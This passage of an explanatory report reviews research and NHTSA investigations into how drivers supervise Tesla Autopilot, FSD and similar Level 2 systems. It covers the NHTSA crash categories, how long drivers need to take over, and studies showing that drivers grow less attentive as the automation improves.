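Suppose a driver wants to move half a metre to the left to avoid a pothole. In one of the other cars, he steers round it and the system then centres the car again. In a Tesla, he has to push against the motor until Autosteer disengages. The resistance then disappears while he is still pushing, so the car may turn further than he meant it to. After the pothole, he has to steer and remember to switch Autosteer back on.

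NHTSA concluded that this design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Schwager and colleagues' results make that more plausible, since their drivers constantly wanted to make small steering corrections. If every correction means a struggle and a restart, drivers will probably make fewer of them and let the car steer. One of the Tesla owners had this problem in sharp bends, where Autopilot did not turn enough and switched off when the owner steered more to stay in the lane.

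Tesla's approach has some merit. Autosteer is either on or off, so a driver who has switched it off knows that it will not come back on by itself. A system that pauses and resumes can also cause mode confusion, if the driver lets go of the wheel before lane centring has returned. NHTSA did not publish a count of such crashes for other makers, so its comparison shows that the designs differ and offers a plausible reason why that matters, but does not show that the other cars crash less.

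### Losing grip on slippery roads

In another 145 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road while Autosteer was in use. It spun or ran wide, left its lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. None of these crashes was fatal either, and NHTSA recorded three injuries among the 53 it studied closely.

A driver who takes over while the car is sliding on a film of water may barely be able to steer it, because turning the wheel changes the car's direction only if the front tyres grip the road. The driver would have needed to slow down earlier. Cruise control can make that less likely, because it holds the set speed on a soaked road until the driver lowers it. A driver who is only resting a hand on the wheel may also miss the lightness in the steering that often comes before a slide.

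Drivers also lose control on wet roads without automation, and NHTSA did not estimate how many of the 145 crashes would have happened anyway. According to its figures, Autosteer did not prevent these slides, and drivers had little chance to correct them once they began.

### When no handover happens

The car gave the driver almost no warning before the Culver City crash. The Model S was following a large SUV or pickup in a carpool lane at about 21 mph (34 km/h), and a fire truck was stopped across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle in front moved right to go around the fire truck. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), cruise control no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated toward its setting of 80 mph (129 km/h), which the driver thought he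 had set to 65 mph (105 km/h).

The collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, when the truck was less than 7 m away. Automatic braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the truck at 31 mph (50 km/h) with Autopilot still on. The driver reported no injuries. Autopilot had warned him about missing lane lines on other days, which may have led him to expect a warning when something was wrong.

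The Chengdu tests produced many failures of this kind. Li and colleagues drove two cars toward eight arrangements of stationary obstacles, mostly at 60 km/h. In nine of the 16 combinations of car and arrangement, the car did not recognise the obstacle and gave no warning. Both cars missed an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone and a cardboard box. Missing the cone is worrying because road crews use cones to close lanes, often where they have moved or removed the lane lines.

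### Does FSD detect poor visibility in time?

If FSD does not detect that fog, dust or glare is impairing its cameras, any failure can occur without a warning to the driver. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA is examining that software as part of its investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

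When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD crashes in reduced visibility in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

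In fog, an alert just before impact comes too late because the driver has little time or distance left to react and brake. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and fog limits the view to 60 m, a stopped vehicle comes into view two seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who takes one second to start braking, and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², still hits it at about 74 km/h. A useful warning would have to be about the fog, long before an obstacle appeared.

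A Level 2 driver can see fog without help and should slow down or take over, but can't see what the cameras see. Low sun may blind a windshield camera while the driver, with the visor down, can still see the road. A driver who has watched FSD cope with light mist also has no obvious way to judge when it will stop coping. NHTSA wrote in its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was their job to intervene.

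Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

Nine crashes among about 3.2 million cars is a small number, but NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have hidden others. The agency has asked for the miles driven in each mode for each month since July 2024, which would help in estimating how often crashes occur per mile.

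NHTSA (2026) opened the new stage of the investigation to assess whether FSD can detect the deterioration and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond." The July letter requires Tesla to state how long FSD takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering the car does before FSD disengages. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (Marquette, 2026) reports that if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency should force a recall.

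## How much time does a driver need to take over?

In experiments, drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to begin steering or braking after a takeover request, and their steering takes roughly another eight seconds to settle. The average time to begin responding ranges from under one second to almost 20 across individual experiments. Most of these drivers were in a simulated Level 3 car, which alerted them when they had to act. An Autopilot driver may have to notice the problem without an alert, and some drivers look straight at a hazard and still do not react.

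### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver on Autopilot is reading the navigation screen when the car begins to follow the wrong line at an exit. The driver has to notice a change, perhaps a chime or a slight lean of the car, look up, and realize that the car is leaving its lane. They then have to get their hands to the wheel and a foot near the brake, choose between steering back and slowing down, act, and steady the car. These stages overlap, because people often reach for the wheel before they know what is wrong.

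A takeover request can draw the driver's eyes away from the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the share of drivers' gaze on the instruments rose to 40% after a takeover request, then fell below 30% once they were driving again.

Reaching the wheel takes time too. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a simulator that reproduced the recorded behaviour of Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot on a winding country road. After 8.7 km without a fault, the simulated car ran wide in a bend and crossed the centre line. Of the 31 drivers still using the automated steering, 29 had their hands on or between their knees. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to start moving their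 hands and another 0.44 seconds to start turning the wheel.

Choosing what to do can be the hardest stage if the right action is unfamiliar. In a second test, the simulated car braked for no reason with a truck behind it, and the driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers did so before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake, nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did nothing. Half of the drivers had read instructions explaining what to do, but they did not do significantly better than the rest.

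Touching the wheel is therefore an early stage of a takeover and does not prove that the driver is in control. A driver can hold the wheel with both hands while still searching for the cause of an alarm. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) measured a similar delay in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*. Thirty people watched videos in a simulated Level 3 car until a voice asked them to take over. On average, they pressed the button for manual driving after 3.12 seconds but made no real steering or pedal input for another 3.89 seconds. Some of this delay was harmless, because in a third of the runs the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed and there was little to do. But when the vehicle ahead braked at 4 m/s², the delay was still 2.73 seconds.

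### Where the 2.7-second average comes from

An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from a takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers treat manual driving as starting when the driver first touches the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, instead use the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

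In the review, average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The review covers 100 English-language papers from 2010 to 2025, found through two research databases.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues calculated these older figures from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The data consist of 520 values, each the average for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, although Liang and colleagues describe them as 520 takeover cases. Zhang and colleagues gave every value the same weight, whether the group had 20 drivers or more than 100.

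The 2.72-second figure is an average of averages, not a time within which most drivers can take over. A few drivers typically take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a car that allows only 2.7 seconds gives the tenth driver too little time. The analysis also leaves out people who never responded, which makes the average too low. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

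The average is also a poor estimate for Autopilot. Only 62 of the 520 values come from Level 2 driving, and they average 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for higher levels. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The researchers also excluded experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which Tesla requires. A driver who follows Tesla's instructions should spend less time reaching for the wheel than other drivers.

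Liang and colleagues calculated a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, using existing data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

### What makes drivers slower

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The highest value, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers were probably checking their mirrors or finishing what they were doing, so a long takeover time does not always mean that the driver struggled.

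The table shows the average effect of other conditions, from experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same. The figures for closed eyes and visual-only warnings each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Compared with | Extra takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning is only visual | Warning includes sound | 1.41 s |
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | No handheld device | 1.33 s |
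| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
| No takeover request | Takeover request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s |
| Visual task, hands free | No other task | 0.29 s |

The effect of practice matters when interpreting the other studies, because in 92 of the 129, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of their takeovers were not their first. A driver whose car has driven without error for months is closer to the first-time group. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over more cautiously, or put less effort into the other task.

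### How much time a car should allow

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment when a crash or lane departure occurs if nobody acts. It has to cover more than the takeover time, because a driver who has just begun to steer still has to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues split it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The reviewed studies recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Where a study also reported takeover times, subtracting these from the budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' limit.

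Experiments often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Some researchers found that this left drivers with a poor understanding of the traffic around them. Another study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm if they can see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need and adjust the time they give to match, but nobody has measured how much extra time to allow for different drivers and roads.

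Designers of a Level 3 car can aim to warn the driver early enough to take over. When Autopilot fails without warning, the driver has only the time that remains after noticing the error.

### How long the steering takes to settle

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone and got five seconds' warning. The researchers measured how much the steering wheel moved in short windows after each takeover, and treated the steering as settled once later windows no longer differed significantly.

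Drivers had their eyes back on the road about two seconds after taking control. Their steering settled after about eight seconds and their speed after eight to ten. These times don't include how long drivers took to take control. With a five-second warning, many drivers would have reached the hazard before they were driving steadily.

One of the four takeovers in each drive required a lane change and another required the driver to park, so some of the steering was part of the task. Eight seconds may therefore be too long for a driver who only has to stay in the lane. But other studies that Gruden and colleagues cite found longer times. When researchers in three experiments asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt in full control, the drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their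 lane for over five minutes after taking over.

One reason may be that drivers need to coordinate their eyes and hands closely to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this coordination breaks down when the car steers, because drivers no longer turn the wheel as they look toward a bend. It cites an experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from automated steering avoided an obstacle less smoothly, and came closer to hitting it, than drivers who had been steering all along.

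### Takeovers in everyday driving

The best recent evidence comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which uses recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, add-on driver-assistance software, although in about two thirds of them the car's own system was driving and openpilot only logged the data. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after a disengagement.

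The researchers excluded turns, lane changes, and stops at lights and signs, which left 6,206 takeovers while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. The median gap between the two was 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake often switches the system off, so this gap is not a reaction time.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The car took a median of about 2.1 seconds to stop closing or regain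 its earlier margin, and in about a quarter of cases it had not done so within five seconds.

A falling time to collision sounds worse than it is. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² more than the car in front, the closing speed reaches zero after 20 m, with 10 m to spare. But time to collision starts to rise only when this difference in braking exceeds

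(closing speed)² / gap = 10² / 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s²

The measure therefore falls at first, even though the driver is already braking hard enough. The result shows that danger often continues after the driver takes control, but it does not mean that most of these drivers responded badly.

Wang and Zhou also tested what prompts drivers to take over. They modelled how people braked after takeovers and compared the model with how the assisted car had been driving beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. The comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

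These results cannot confirm or refute the 2.7-second average, because most simulator studies measure time from a takeover request, and nobody knows when the drivers on the road first noticed a problem. People in simulators are also often busy with a video or a game until the alarm, while many of the drivers on the road saw a reason to intervene and did so. The road dataset contains no failures that a driver missed altogether. In both kinds of study, the driver's first input comes well before the end of the takeover. On the road, drivers braked briefly but kept correcting their steering for several seconds.

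The main sample is of little use for studying exits, because the researchers removed clips in which the car left its lane or the road divided. They separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. Of these, 16.3% involved sharp curves, 9.2% involved merges, splits or changing lane lines, and 7.7% involved lane lines that were hard to see. The most common situation, at 43.1%, was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead.

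### Distances at an exit and on a curve

At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels 31.3 m every second.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average lane-departure warning from one car in the Chengdu track tests | 0.56 s | 18 m |
| Average takeover time in Level 2 experiments | 2.14 s | 67 m |
| Average takeover time in all experiments | 2.72 s | 85 m |
| Common time budget for distracted drivers | 7 s | 219 m |
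| Time for steering to settle after a takeover | 8 s | 250 m |

At an exit with a 3-degree ramp, a car that follows the wrong line can leave its lane in about one second. The car takes 2.2 seconds to travel from the tip of the gore area to the point where the gore is as wide as a traffic lane, so a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond would already be past that point.

Some exits allow more time. In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla began steering toward the gore 5.9 seconds and 171 m before it hit the barrier. A driver who noticed at once and took 2.7 seconds to respond would have had about 94 m left. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² would have taken about 51 m, so an average response could have prevented the crash. But the 5.9 seconds began with a slight movement of the steering, which is easy to miss.

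Drivers have less time to take over on curves. In the three bends where one of Li and colleagues' test cars left its lane, the warning came an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand, as the table shows. A driver who waited for that warning and then took 2.14 seconds, the Level 2 average, would start to respond about 1.6 seconds after the car left its lane.

Paula and colleagues tested 31 drivers in a simulated car that crossed the centre line in a bend with a radius of 190 m, with an oncoming vehicle 2.75 seconds away. All of them ended up in the oncoming lane and stayed there for an average of 1.91 seconds. They recovered quickly; a driver who took 2.7 seconds just to begin steering would have done so at about the moment of the collision.

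The researchers meant this as a best case. The drivers were 24 to 46 years old, had no other task and could see the oncoming vehicle. They still did not steer until the car reached the line, because it had taken every earlier bend correctly. The warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line, compared with about a second in the real test drives. Paula and colleagues put the full steering response, from the crossing to the largest turn of the wheel, at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, and recommend a warning at least 1.74 seconds before the car reaches its limit. Even that may be too little time for a driver who must first work out what the warning means.

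### When nothing tells the driver to act

Most takeover experiments begin with a takeover request, so they leave out the part of the task that matters most at Level 2: deciding that a takeover is necessary. Li and colleagues describe a December 2022 crash in which a car using Level 2 assistance hit an engineering vehicle in roadworks on a well-lit, straight expressway. There were cones, signs and tail lights ahead, but the car gave no warning or takeover request.

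Experiments on silent failures are rarer. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made automated steering fail without an alert. Drivers' response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. A model based on the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Because response times vary with these conditions, adding a fixed allowance to the 2.7-second average would not give a reliable figure for Autopilot.

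Even drivers who are watching the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been explicitly told about the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

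The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. A test track may exaggerate the problem, since people may trust the organisers to keep them safe, and a bag poses little threat. But it is natural to expect the car to respond after it has handled everything else for half an hour. At 70 mph, a driver who waits one second to see whether the car will brake travels 31 m in that time, even while watching the hazard and holding the wheel.

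## Do drivers keep watching the road while the car steers?

Many drivers watch the road less closely when the car steers, and some look away long enough to hit things they could have avoided. Field studies of Tesla and Volvo drivers mostly support this, but the samples are small and the size of the change varies widely. The studies provide much weaker evidence about how often an inattentive driver misses an error that matters.

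### Why supervising is harder than driving

A driver steering by hand has to look at the road every few seconds to keep the car from drifting. Autosteer removes that need. The driver still has to watch for hazards but has little else to do, and on most trips nothing goes wrong. The University of Sydney warns that alertness can fall after only ten minutes of this kind of driving, and that bored drivers tend to look for stimulation, such as a phone or a movie.

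Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this loss of attention during long periods of monitoring. NASA researchers found a version of it in highly automated cockpits, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. Pilots had trouble following what the automation was doing, and they found it harder to monitor the better it performed.

Trust also grows with each uneventful trip, even in a car with a known fault. Walter Huang had corrected his Tesla near the Mountain View barrier before his fatal crash there. But if the car passed the barrier safely on most mornings, looking away there usually had no consequences. Drivers become complacent this way, checking the system less often than its faults require. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes Elon Musk as saying that serious accidents almost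 always involve experienced users who have become too used to the system.

In an IIHS survey, 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022).

Looking away for longer can also be a fairly rational response to a car that usually stays in its lane. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) simulates a driver who divides attention between the road and a search task on the car's screen. While looking at the screen, the simulated driver becomes less certain of the car's position, and looks up once the expected harm from that uncertainty outweighs the benefit of finishing the search. With lane centring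 on, the expected harm rises more slowly, so glances get longer, though they shorten again in curves. The model reproduced how glance lengths changed with lane centring in recordings of real drivers.

A driver who behaves like this adapts to the car's usual performance. That works well until the car does something unusual.

Drivers who keep steering may stay more involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop centring the car. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that Ford and Nissan owners were 40% to 48% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they took their hands off the wheel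 when they shouldn't. Each pair included one system that requires hands on the wheel and one that allows hands-free driving, so the hands-on requirement alone does not explain the gap. But the owners reported their own behaviour, and people who buy Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas.

### Can a better system be harder to supervise?

If drivers watch less as a system improves, the improvement could make driving more dangerous. What matters for safety is how often the car makes an error that the driver also misses:

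missed errors per km = errors per km × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 km and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, misses one in 1,000. That gives one missed error every 100,000 km. An update then cuts the errors to one every 2,000 km. If the driver relaxes and now misses one in 20, a missed error occurs every 40,000 km, so the better software has made the car less safe. The update improves safety only if the driver misses fewer than one error in 50.

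Better automation makes driving less safe only if drivers' attention falls faster than the software improves. A system that almost never fails could be safe with hardly any supervision. The most worrying stage comes before that, when the car drives well enough for drivers to relax but still needs them to supervise it.

A proper test would randomly assign drivers to more and less reliable versions of the same system, let them use it for weeks, and then expose everyone to the same failure. If the argument is right, a larger share of the drivers with the more reliable version would miss it. To work out the net effect, researchers would also need each version's error rate. Tesla could run a weaker version of this test by comparing the same owners before and after an FSD update, counting errors that nobody corrected as well as those that drivers caught. It would need a large fleet, because at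 one error every 2,000 km, someone who drives 15,000 km a year meets only seven or eight.

Glance data alone cannot settle this. They can show that drivers look away more, but not whether the extra risk outweighs the better software.

### The early finding that Autopilot drivers stayed alert

*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018), one of the first studies of Tesla drivers, followed 16 owners for three days and found that they looked away from the road about as much with Autopilot as without it. The study was so small and short that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

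Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used far more data in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations," meaning ones that could in theory have led to a crash. They then judged from the recordings whether the driver had responded in time. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drivers had anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other," and no responses were late or missed. Fridman and colleagues called this "functional vigilance," and Musk publicised the result.

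The drivers' record of no misses in 8,729 tricky situations is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a real problem. As a rule of thumb, when something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or one in 2,900 here. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met a tricky situation every 13 miles. At the highest rate, one in 2,900, they would miss one about every 37,500 miles, which some owners drive in three years.

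A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose cases by starting from disengagements, most of which happen because the driver has done something. If Autopilot drifted toward a line while the driver was looking at a phone, and then corrected itself, there was no disengagement and the case never entered the sample. The sample therefore overrepresents drivers who were paying attention.

The participants were also unusual. Edward Niedermeyer points out in The Drive that people who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass checks of their criminal and driving records and received more training than a normal buyer. Others drove their own Teslas, and the researchers recruited some of them through online forums, where many members are fans of the company and may have wanted to make Autopilot look good. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but his points about recruitment still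 hold.

Fridman and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their study, including that Autopilot's frequent imperfections may have kept drivers alert. If so, the result may not apply to the smoother systems that followed.

### Longer glances away from the road

Another MIT team measured where drivers looked rather than whether they responded in time. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 highway drives in which the driver switched Autopilot off in a non-critical situation. They compared each driver's glances just before and just after the switch to manual driving.

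With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. The most common and longest off-road glances were unrelated to driving and went down or to the central screen, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels 63 m in two seconds, far enough to leave its lane if it is pointing two degrees off course.

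One weakness of this comparison is that people often switch Autopilot off because they are about to change lanes or exit, and then they have to check their mirrors and side windows. Some of the extra attention after the handover may therefore be due to the manoeuvre rather than to manual driving. The manoeuvre is a less convincing explanation for the long glances at the screen.

These results conflict less with the earlier finding than they seem to. A driver can look at the screen for three seconds on an empty straight road and still watch closely when traffic bunches up ahead. That driver would count as inattentive in a glance study and as vigilant in a study of difficult situations. Jokinen and colleagues' model predicts similar behaviour, with long glances on straight roads and short ones in bends.

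This strategy protects drivers against trouble they can see coming, such as heavy traffic, roadworks or a bad exit they already know, but not against a sudden swerve on a clear road.

### New users over four weeks

The IIHS and MIT lent cars to volunteers for four weeks at a time and recorded them driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports early results. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which centres the car in its lane and controls its speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

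Those figures came from ten people. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that group (A below) and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers in the Boston area. Analysts coded the video for tasks that occupied both the eyes and the hands, such as using a phone, working the car's controls, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these tasks on highways and similar roads.

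| Group and weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B fit the idea of growing trust, since their drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. But Group B's 24.7% comes from only about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people (last column), or roughly nine minutes of distraction. Most of the data comes from Group C, whose drivers were distracted nearly a third of the time from the start.

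Reagan and colleagues also compared the odds of distraction, meaning the chance that a driver was distracted divided by the chance that the driver was not. In the last two weeks, group B's odds were 3.32 times as high with Pilot Assist as with manual driving (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 5.45). The ratios for groups A and C were 1.21 and 1.34, and neither was statistically significant. Group C's raw percentages suggest a higher ratio of about 2.2, but the model's figure of 1.34 accounts for differences between individuals. The people who used Pilot Assist most may therefore have been more distracted in general.

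In June 2017, between groups A and B, Volvo updated the software so that the steering stayed on in places where it used to cut out, including exits without lane lines. A second update, before group C, made the hands-off warnings more noticeable. Group C was the most distracted, but the researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained the drivers. For instance, group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. The experiment therefore doesn't properly test the reliability argument, because it can't separate the effects of the software updates from those of recruitment and training.

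Other research suggests that supervising can take more effort than driving. McDonnell and colleagues, cited by Reagan and colleagues, measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks with partial automation. After six weeks, workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving. It had fallen since the first drive only on simple stretches of interstate. Some Tesla owners also told Nordhoff and De Winter that they found FSD more tiring than driving. The extra effort may lead some drivers to stop supervising.

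The matching Tesla study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car reminded them 3,858 times to apply some force to the wheel. Analysts coded the video from ten seconds before each set of reminders to ten seconds after it.

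Around ordinary, first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares spent on activities unrelated to driving and on looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points. These reminders increased from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, but drivers learned to avoid the more insistent warnings, which fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Mueller and colleagues concluded that people had learned how long they could do something else before the car alerted them.

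Off-road glances rose, but glances at the car's display fell by 8 points over the same period, so the time drivers spent looking at the road may have hardly changed. The figures cover only the moments around reminders, not whole trips, and the study had no comparison with manual driving. In about a third of the ordinary cases, the analysts could not tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The change in hand position is the clearest result.

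People may also behave better when they know a camera is recording them, so drivers are probably more distracted in everyday driving than in these studies. This matters less when comparing manual and assisted driving, because the cameras ran during both.

### Hands-free systems and FSD

Hands-free systems remove one source of driver involvement. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer report that 14 drivers who each drove a car with Super Cruise for a month kept both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time. When the system switched itself off, they took control in 2.4 seconds if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if they had a hand on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 m in the extra 0.6 seconds. But these drivers were warned, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly drivers respond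 to silent failures.

Cameras can track a driver's eyes when the driver's hands are off the wheel, but eye direction is an imperfect guide to attention. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics discussed this problem in April 2026 in connection with fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Pnina Gershon, a researcher there, describes "check behaviors," in which a driver glances at the road just long enough to prevent an alert and then looks away again. An analyst would record that glance as attention to the road. The test-track experiments also found that even a driver who looks steadily at an obstacle may fail to act.

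Most public information about how closely FSD users watch the road comes from Tesla and reviewers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety figures for FSD (Supervised), covers 513 million lane changes in North America. In the seven seconds before each lane change, the car issued a driver-monitoring warning in 2.5% of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla describes this as high driver attentiveness.

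The sample is enormous, but it measures warnings rather than attention. A driver who looks away too briefly to trigger a warning counts as attentive, as does one who has learned to avoid warnings by glancing at the road. The figures also include moments when the car is signalling and moving sideways, which may prompt drivers to look up. It would be more informative if Tesla published where drivers look on ordinary stretches of highway, and where the same drivers look when driving manually.

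Reviewers are more worried. According to CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (2026), AMCI Testing, an independent vehicle-testing company, drove 1,000 miles on FSD and concluded that drivers lower their guard when the system runs smoothly in good conditions, then fail to intervene when it makes a sudden error. Electrek published a similar opinion from a driver with ten years' experience of Tesla's systems, who had always paid attention but stopped because version 14 worked so well. These are the impressions of a few people, but they fit the reliability argument.

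Wang and Zhou's 16,446 clips, the largest recent set of takeovers, cannot be used to test those impressions because they include no video of the driver's face. They contain road video, pedal and steering inputs, and data from the car.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Crash investigators instead start with cases in which something went badly wrong. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in the same study that identified the accidental steering overrides. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, it studied camera footage, data recorders and logs in depth. For another 510, up to August 2023, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA sorted all 956 crashes as follows.

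| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
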